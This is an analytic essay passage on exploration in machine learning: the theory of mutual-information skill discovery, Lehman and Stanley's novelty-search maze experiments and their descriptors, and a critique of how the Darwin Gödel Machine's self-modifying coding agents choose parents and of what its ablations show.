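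If the robot is later rewarded for time in the middle room, pressing 3 would earn it 40% of the maximum, but each of its learned skills would earn only 20%. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the training generally finds at most as many distinct skills as there are states. The exceptions are special cases where several policies happen to be equally far from the average. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions can have 4¹⁰ (more than a million) policies that are each best for some reward. The training would find at most 10 of them, and asking for more skills would only produce duplicates.

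### The best start against the worst reward

Their other result is more favourable. Instead of choosing among its skills, an agent can treat their average as a starting point and adapt from there when it learns the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost of adapting from a starting distribution ρ to a reward r as

cost(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of [best achievable reward − reward under ρ* + D(ρ*‖ρ)]

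where ρ* is the agent's distribution over states after it adapts. The first two terms make up the regret, which is how far the agent still falls short of the best policy. The last term charges it for changing its behaviour. The theorem states that the starting point with the lowest worst-case cost, over every possible reward, is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information.

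An agent can always adapt completely, which leaves no regret, only the divergence between the best distribution and the start. So for any reward, the lowest possible sum of regret and divergence is at most the divergence from the start to the farthest achievable distribution. An adversary can choose a reward that forces the agent to this maximum. In the example, suppose the robot starts from 40/20/40 and the reward is 0.69 in the left room and 0 in the middle, with an enormous penalty in the right. The robot can then do no better than switch to pressing button 1 all the time, which gives a divergence of 0.8 bits, or 0.55 in the natural-logarithm units of the formula.

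The best start is therefore the point whose farthest achievable distribution is as near as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to placing a facility that must serve every customer. From 40/20/40, the farthest policies are 0.8 bits away. If the robot starts by spending a third of its time in each room, which it could do by mixing the buttons, they are 0.86 bits away. The uniform start has higher entropy but prepares the robot less well for the worst reward.

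The guarantee depends on the stated form of adaptation. The cost formula corresponds to a single exact step of an optimisation method that works directly on the distribution over states. A real agent has to collect data and adjust a network's weights, and it may not be able to predict how those adjustments will change the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic and idealized".

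"Without a reward function" is accurate if it refers to tasks, since the agent receives no task reward during this training, but the program still has an objective. It maximises mutual information between skills and states, and under the theorem's assumptions this amounts to making the hardest later task as easy as possible. That description could be false, unlike a score written to match a record. It also implies a particular starting point, which could differ from the one reached by preparing for an average task. Novelty search doesn't maximise this mutual information, so the theorem doesn't show that it has the same objective.

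### Disputes and extensions

Later researchers have questioned whether mutual information is the right quantity to maximise. In *Task Adaptation from Skills*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied skills as starting points and found that adaptation depends on the skills being diverse and easy to separate, which maximising mutual information doesn't guarantee. One of their alternatives uses Wasserstein distance. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) likewise warns that methods based on Kullback–Leibler divergence can leave much of the state space unvisited. For example, if two skills that stop a metre apart are already perfectly distinguishable, moving them ten metres apart adds no mutual information.

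Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, start from the same regret objective but conclude that the best starting point is the uniform distribution over states. The conclusions differ because Eysenbach and colleagues let the adversary choose only distributions that some policy can achieve, while the formula in *SEMDICE* includes no such limit. In the three-room example, an unrestricted adversary could demand that the robot spend all its time in the middle room, which is impossible. That target is 2.3 bits from the 40/20/40 start but only 1.6 bits from the uniform one, so the uniform start is better if such targets are allowed and worse if targets must be achievable. In experiments, Lee and colleagues found that their method adapted to new tasks more efficiently than other methods that maximise state entropy, which supports the algorithm but doesn't settle which set of targets is right.

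Other work measures performance on the average task instead of the worst one. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) studies agents that must respond to a new reward without further training, and shows how to maximise their average performance over several kinds of random reward. One kind is "white noise", in which each state's reward is independent of every other state's. VISR, an earlier method that combines a diversity criterion with another technique, comes very close to maximising average performance on white-noise rewards, though its designers did not set out to do this. The hidden-objective critique can therefore be proved in this case.

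Policies that are best on average don't hedge between possible tasks. Suppose an agent's compressed description of its task is the same for "go left" and "go right", and 60% of such tasks are "go left". The policy with the best average always goes left, so it succeeds on 60% of tasks and fails on the rest. Tossing a coin succeeds only half the time, but it does so on both kinds of task. A broad set of training targets doesn't guarantee a broad result either. Ollivier also warns that training only for dense random rewards, such as white noise, can produce surprisingly narrow features (the quantities the agent uses to describe a task).

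In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) analyse a method that compresses an environment into lists of numbers, from which an agent can work out a policy for any reward. For the method to be exact for every reward, the lists must be at least as long as the number of combinations of state and action, which is 40 for an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, and infinite if states are continuous. With shorter lists, the predicted value of the best policy can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. Yet Zheng and colleagues also built a simplified version with short lists, and it beat the original method by 24% on average across ten control benchmarks.

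### Broad relative to what?

Each of these measures needs something from outside the search. Entropy needs a list of outcomes, divergence needs a reference distribution, Wasserstein distance needs a measure of distance between outcomes, and regret needs a set of targets. Even Solomonoff induction, a very broad bias, depends on a choice of programming language.

Changing these choices can reverse a ranking. Search A looked broader than B on every measure except the average after two picks. But if only the four outcomes that B can produce matter, B has a 94% chance of producing any given one of them within ten picks, while A has a 52% chance for at least three of them.

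The comparison still works, because two people who agree on the eight outcomes, the number of picks and whether they care about the average or the worst case will get the same numbers. Anyone who then calls B the broader search has to say that half of the outcomes don't matter, and others can ask why. The dispute between *SEMDICE* and Eysenbach and colleagues is also about which outcomes matter. Neither result is wrong, and a reader who knows that a robot can't stay in the middle room has a good reason to prefer the restricted set of targets.

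We can also check how much a conclusion depends on the choice of targets. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) compares three families of tasks: reaching a random state, collecting rewards spread over all states, and collecting a few rewards scattered at random. The same features give the best average performance on all three, so people who disagree about the targets can sometimes still agree on the best features. The result assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy, and the best features depend on that policy, so a reference is still needed.

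The breadth of an open-ended search is harder to measure, because nobody can list outcomes that nobody has thought of. Researchers can still choose a behaviour descriptor and measure how evenly the search covers the behaviours that the descriptor distinguishes. But a search that covers these evenly may be narrow in a way the descriptor doesn't record, so a claim of breadth is more convincing if it holds under several descriptors, preferably including some that the search's designers didn't choose.

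## What experiments show about built-in biases

Maze experiments with novelty search are useful for studying built-in biases because researchers have separately changed the maze walls, the descriptor and the networks, and recorded how often a robot still reached the goal. Searches that use language models to propose changes are newer, and which of their biases matter is harder to determine.

### The 2011 maze experiments

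Lehman and Stanley kept the robot's sensors, the mutations and the small starting networks the same whether they rewarded novelty, rewarded closeness to the goal or assigned random scores. A run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal before the program tested 250,000 networks.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
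| Harder | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Harder, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

On the easier maze, novelty search tested about 18,000 networks on average before it succeeded, and the search for closeness tested about 56,000. On the harder one, closeness to the goal was no better as a guide than random numbers. (Lehman and Stanley give its successes as three in one passage and four in another, which makes no difference to this conclusion.)

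The search for closeness failed even though NEAT, the evolutionary method behind all three searches, protects networks with unusual structures from competition with the rest. This protection keeps only the networks' structures varied, and networks with different structures can drive a robot into the same dead end.

### Changing the descriptor

Novelty search still worked after some large changes to the descriptor. In one set of runs, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times along the way, so that each behaviour consisted of 400 numbers instead of two. This gave behaviours vastly more ways to be new, but the search did not take significantly longer to solve the harder maze.

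They also made the descriptor coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two up to about 17 million by 17 million, with 40 runs on each. Only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 tests. With the slowest grid, four by four, the search took about 117,000 tests on average, roughly three times as many as with the original descriptor. The search succeeded consistently even with the two-by-two grid, which distinguishes only four places.

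Distance from the goal was the exception, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor distinguishes far more than four behaviours, so a lack of detail can't explain the failure. However, it can group a robot stuck in a dead end with one in an open corridor on the other side of the goal, whereas a coarse grid groups only robots that stop near each other.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, explain in general terms when a descriptor harms the search by treating different networks as alike. The effect depends on the networks' prospects, meaning how likely their descendants are to reach each level of fitness after a given number of generations. If two networks have the same prospects, treating them as alike saves the search from exploring both, but if their prospects differ, the search may overlook the more promising one. Experiments in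 mazes and in an artificial test problem substantially supported these predictions.

An engineer can't use this account to choose a descriptor, because nobody can calculate these prospects for a realistic problem, and anyone who knew them all would already have the solution. It does clarify that, as Kistemaker and Whiteson point out, the engineer needs to know which features of behaviour affect fitness, but not how they affect it. In the maze, the engineer needs to know that the robot's location matters, but not which way the robot should go. An objective function also has to reward moving in the right direction, and the one based on closeness to the goal did not.

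All the descriptors that worked in the maze recorded location in some form, so the tolerance that Lehman and Stanley found may not extend to other kinds of descriptor. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) give the direction the robot faces at the end as an example of a descriptor that should fail, because a robot can face every direction by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

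### Walls, growing networks and a walking robot

Removing two outer walls from the maze hurt novelty search more than any of these changes to the descriptor. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for search that rewarded closeness to the goal. A robot could now leave the maze and stop somewhere new in the open space outside without learning to steer around anything.

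The walls limit how much novelty a robot can achieve without learning to navigate, even though they don't point to the goal. This is good evidence for critics who count the domain as guidance. But random selection solved the harder maze only four times in 40 with all the walls in place, so the walls help mainly in combination with the novelty score.

The effect of growing the networks is harder to assess. Lehman and Stanley think growth explains why the 400-number descriptor did no harm, since a network usually has to be large to produce erratic wandering and NEAT starts with small ones. They didn't repeat those runs with full-sized networks, so this is a conjecture. With the two-number descriptor, growth seems to be unnecessary. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with networks that had random structures from the start, and without NEAT's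 protection for unusual ones. Searching for novelty alone still found solutions fastest, while combining novelty with closeness to the goal gave more exact solutions.

On the easier maze, the successful networks from novelty search had 25 connections on average, compared with 67 for those from the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley take this as a sign that novelty search builds complexity more efficiently. But NEAT adds connections as a run goes on, and the novelty runs were about a third as long, which could account for much of the difference.

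In a second task, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for a search that rewarded distance. Once a second, the descriptor recorded the robot's distance from its start, squared to match the objective function. Squaring makes an extra metre count as more novel the farther the robot has already gone. Two robots that stop 1 and 2 metres away differ by 3 units (4 − 1), while two that stop 4 and 5 metres away differ by 9 (25 − 16).

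The squaring biases the descriptor slightly towards the objective. This bias can't fully explain novelty search's success, because the search that rewarded distance directly did worse. But Lehman and Stanley didn't test a version without the squaring, so how much the bias contributed is unknown.

### Does novelty search cover behaviours evenly?

Lehman and Stanley's defence was that novelty favours no particular part of the search space. In *Novelty search*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) make the stronger claim that, in the long run, the method behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. Such sampling would be useful because a program can choose networks but can't choose behaviours directly.

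Covering behaviours uniformly would still leave the search biased over networks, since some behaviours come from far more networks than others. And even if coverage eventually becomes uniform, a maze run stops at the first success, so its length depends on the order in which the search reaches different places.

Doncieux and colleagues measured coverage in the harder maze, in a task where a robot arm pushes a ball, and in a simple mathematical problem. At intervals during each run, they made thousands of mutated copies of every network in the population, which they used only for measurement. For the maze and the arm, they divided the possible end positions into 2,500 cells. They recorded what share of the cells the copies reached and how evenly the copies spread over them.

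In the maze and the arm task, the copies from novelty search soon reached nearly all the reachable cells and continued to do so for the rest of the 1,000 generations. Copies from goal-directed and random selection reached fewer cells and spread less evenly. The robot in this version of the maze had no sensor for the direction of the goal, and its network had a fixed structure, so wide coverage doesn't require the goal sensor or the growing networks of the 2011 experiments. In the mathematical problem, even random selection eventually reached the whole space.

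Another comparison changed the definition of newness. One search rewarded robots for stopping as far as possible outside the region that earlier robots had covered. It pushed the population to the edges of the space and kept it there, and coverage fell. Both this search and novelty search reward new behaviour in the ordinary sense, but only novelty search kept exploring broadly.

Doncieux and colleagues also restarted some searches with random networks. Searches that kept updating their record of past behaviours quickly regained their coverage, but those with a frozen record did not, because the same places kept scoring highly however often robots stopped there. This supports Lehman and Stanley's argument that novelty works differently from a fixed objective.

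However, the measure of evenness ignores cells that no copy reaches, so it has to be read together with the other measure. Copies that land equally often in only ten cells get a perfect score for evenness. The cells also divide up the same final positions that novelty search rewards, so the results don't show whether the robots took varied routes. Other researchers have found that novelty search produced less varied or adaptable offspring than goal-directed search. Doncieux and colleagues suspect that this happens when populations are small, or when behaviours such as walking are so fragile that most mutations ruin them.

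### When the coverage is uneven

A simpler example shows how the distance measure and the mutations can each make coverage uneven. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) uses behaviours that all lie on a spiral with 15 turns. It measures the distance between two behaviours either in a straight line or along the spiral, and mutates either a candidate's angle or its distance along the spiral.

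When novelty search explores a spiral, the way distance is measured and the way candidates are mutated both affect the result. Measured in a straight line, points near the centre are close to many others, so they look less novel than points near the outside. Changing the angle by a fixed amount also moves a candidate about 15 times as far on the outermost turn as at the end of the first. Without an archive, novelty search covered the whole spiral only when Salehi and colleagues used distance along the curve for both measuring novelty and mutating candidates. With angle mutations, it got stuck near the outer edge whichever distance measure they used.

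A large archive corrected both biases. As the outer turns filled up, the novelty score pushed the search back towards the centre, then outwards again, in smaller and smaller swings. Returning to old places made full coverage possible, although researchers usually explain the archive as a way to prevent such returns. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 entries were too small, and consistent success required more than 1,000.

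Lehman and Stanley solved the harder maze in all 40 runs with an archive of only 250. The maze robot needed to reach just one place, while the search on the spiral had to cover everything, so an archive large enough for the maze can be too small for the spiral.

Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that the archive as a whole has objectives, which are to leave no large gaps in the space and to keep its entries from crowding together. He tested a simplified novelty search in an unlimited five-dimensional space, comparing candidates directly instead of by their behaviour. The search stopped closing the largest gaps within 500 generations for all seven combinations of population size and number of offspring, although it could still add entries.

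This is evidence against the idea that rewarding novelty guarantees endless discovery. It is weaker evidence about crowding, because Wiegand defines an uncrowded archive by the smallest distance between entries but describes estimating it from the largest. The largest distance grows as the archive spreads out, even if many entries are close together.

### Descriptors that a program derives or learns

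Letting a program produce a descriptor might remove any dependence on its designer's beliefs. In *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) start from a formal list of the things in a task, such as robots, gates and walls. Their program then calculates features such as the size of each group, its average state and the distances between groups. In three tasks for teams of robots, the resulting descriptors did about as well as ones experimenters designed for the task.

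The experimenter still decides what goes on the list. Gomes and colleagues also tested a version that gives each feature the weight

weight = 0.25 + I(F; k)

where I(F; k) is the mutual information between the candidates' fitness scores F and feature k. If this is 1 for one feature and 0 for another, the first has five times the weight of the second. They also added fitness as a second objective alongside novelty. The hidden-objective critique is plainly right about the weighted version, since the formula for the descriptor contains the fitness score.

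Other programs learn the descriptor without using fitness. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* describes a system that trains an autoencoder on data gathered during the search. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data into a few numbers, which here serve as the descriptor, and then approximately reconstructs the original from them. The system also favours candidates whose observations the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

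On three tasks with rare rewards, this system did about as well as existing methods that used more prior information. But it also switches to ordinary reward-seeking around any reward it finds, so its overall performance doesn't isolate the effect of the learned descriptor. Learning the descriptor also introduces a bias. If the observations are images, for example, a large robot arm may take up more of the descriptor than the small ball it is supposed to move, because the arm changes more pixels.

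Whether novelty search beats random sampling can depend on how behaviours are described. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) counts the distinct group behaviours that different methods discovered in robot swarms. With features that people had designed, novelty search found between 18% and 32% more behaviours than the best random sampling, depending on how a program grouped similar behaviours. With a descriptor learned from swarm behaviour, random sampling found more under one of the grouping methods. With ResNet18, an image network not trained on swarms, random sampling always found more.

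Random sampling with ResNet18 found about as many behaviours as novelty search did with the other descriptors. So ResNet18 was reasonably good at sorting behaviours that a random search had found, but poor at guiding novelty search. The researchers think the untrained descriptor led novelty search to many uninteresting behaviours. A search that rewards differences can therefore do worse than random sampling, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems.

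### How the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents

In the maze, mutations were random changes to a network. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-modifying coding agents, language models propose and write the changes. Zhang and colleagues started it with one agent and let it produce 80 more. Any new agent that runs and can still edit code goes into an archive, however low its benchmark score. The chance that the system picks an agent as a parent is proportional to

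weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. With no children, an agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.047. The stronger agent is then more than ten times as likely to become a parent. Once it has ten working children its weight is about 0.045, so the weaker agent, if still childless, becomes slightly more likely.

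The second factor, which Zhang and colleagues call a "novelty bonus", only counts children and doesn't compare agents. A new agent that behaves exactly like its parent gets the full bonus. The bonus isn't a novelty score by the standards of novelty search, and the benchmark is the only measure of behaviour in the formula.

The benchmark also affects the changes themselves, because OpenAI's o1 model suggests each improvement after reading the log of a task that the parent failed. The parent then implements the suggestion in its own code. The instructions to o1 contain further preferences, including one for improvements that would help with any project and one against workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool.

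### What the ablations compare

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. The table shows the best scores on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, for the full system and three altered versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
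| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the version without an archive as lacking open-ended exploration. It made almost no progress, and they conclude that such exploration is essential. But removing the archive also removed the benchmark's influence on the choice of parents, because the latest working agent is always the parent, even if it scores worse than its predecessor. The result shows that being able to return to earlier agents helps, but not that a search does better with less of an objective, since this version followed the score less closely than the full system did.

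The version that always modifies the best scorer tests that idea more closely, and it did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent also scored below their own parents, so a search that only built on the current leader might have abandoned that lineage. But unlike the best-scorer version, the full system both gives weaker agents a chance and favours agents with few children, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

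No version chose parents from the archive at random. A version that did would have been the counterpart of the random scores in the maze. Without one, we can't tell how much the benchmark's influence on parent selection helped.

The numbers are also less certain than they look in the table. On Polyglot, the gap between 38% and 30% is four tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for the altered versions. The comparison also doesn't hold spending equal, since a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive, or with the starting agent writing every change, cost about $10,000.

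### How narrow was the benchmark's influence?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their agents had become specialised in the tasks that guided the search. Improvements from the SWE-bench run carried over to the other benchmark better than those from the Polyglot run. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark, twice as many tasks as the starting agent and nearly as many as the best agent from the Polyglot run, which solved 30.7%. The agent from the Polyglot run solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, only a little above the starting agent's 20.0%.

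In another run they varied the tasks directly, scoring agents only on Python problems. The resulting agent did slightly better in Python, and worse in other languages, than one from a run that used all the languages. The narrow objective thus produced some specialisation, but the agent still did much better than the starting agent in languages not used to select it.

Changing the language model inside a finished agent gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer Anthropic model, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point when run with Claude models. Zhang and colleagues read both results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models. The second gain is too small to support that, and may mean that some of the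 improvements suited only the model they had evolved with.

### The language model's own habits

All these experiments replaced the model after the search had finished. None changed the model that proposed improvements during the search, so they can't show whether its tendencies kept the search narrow.

The maze experimenters knew the distribution of their mutations because they had chosen it. Nobody has written down the distribution of changes that o1 tends to generate, and selection can work only with those changes. If a model generates a certain kind of change once in every 1,000 proposals, the chance of seeing it in 80 steps is about 8%, whichever rule is used to pick the parents. Zhang and colleagues note that every archived agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so any path to improvement remains possible given enough computing power. That is true in principle, but a path that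 depends on a rare change could take far more than 80 steps.

Besides benchmark scores, they report the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51% for the full system and 33% for two of the altered versions. Neither figure measures how varied the agents were. Measuring the variety of a model's answers outside the search wouldn't settle the matter either, because two suggestions can describe the same change in different words, and a short list may include all the useful ones.

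A direct test would keep the benchmark and the selection rule fixed, replace the model that proposes the changes, and compare the resulting agents by a descriptor chosen in advance. It would also help explain why the self-modifying Lean proof agents kept returning to the same solutions. Their designers attributed this to the fixed benchmark, but a model that repeatedly proposes the same few changes could also cause it.
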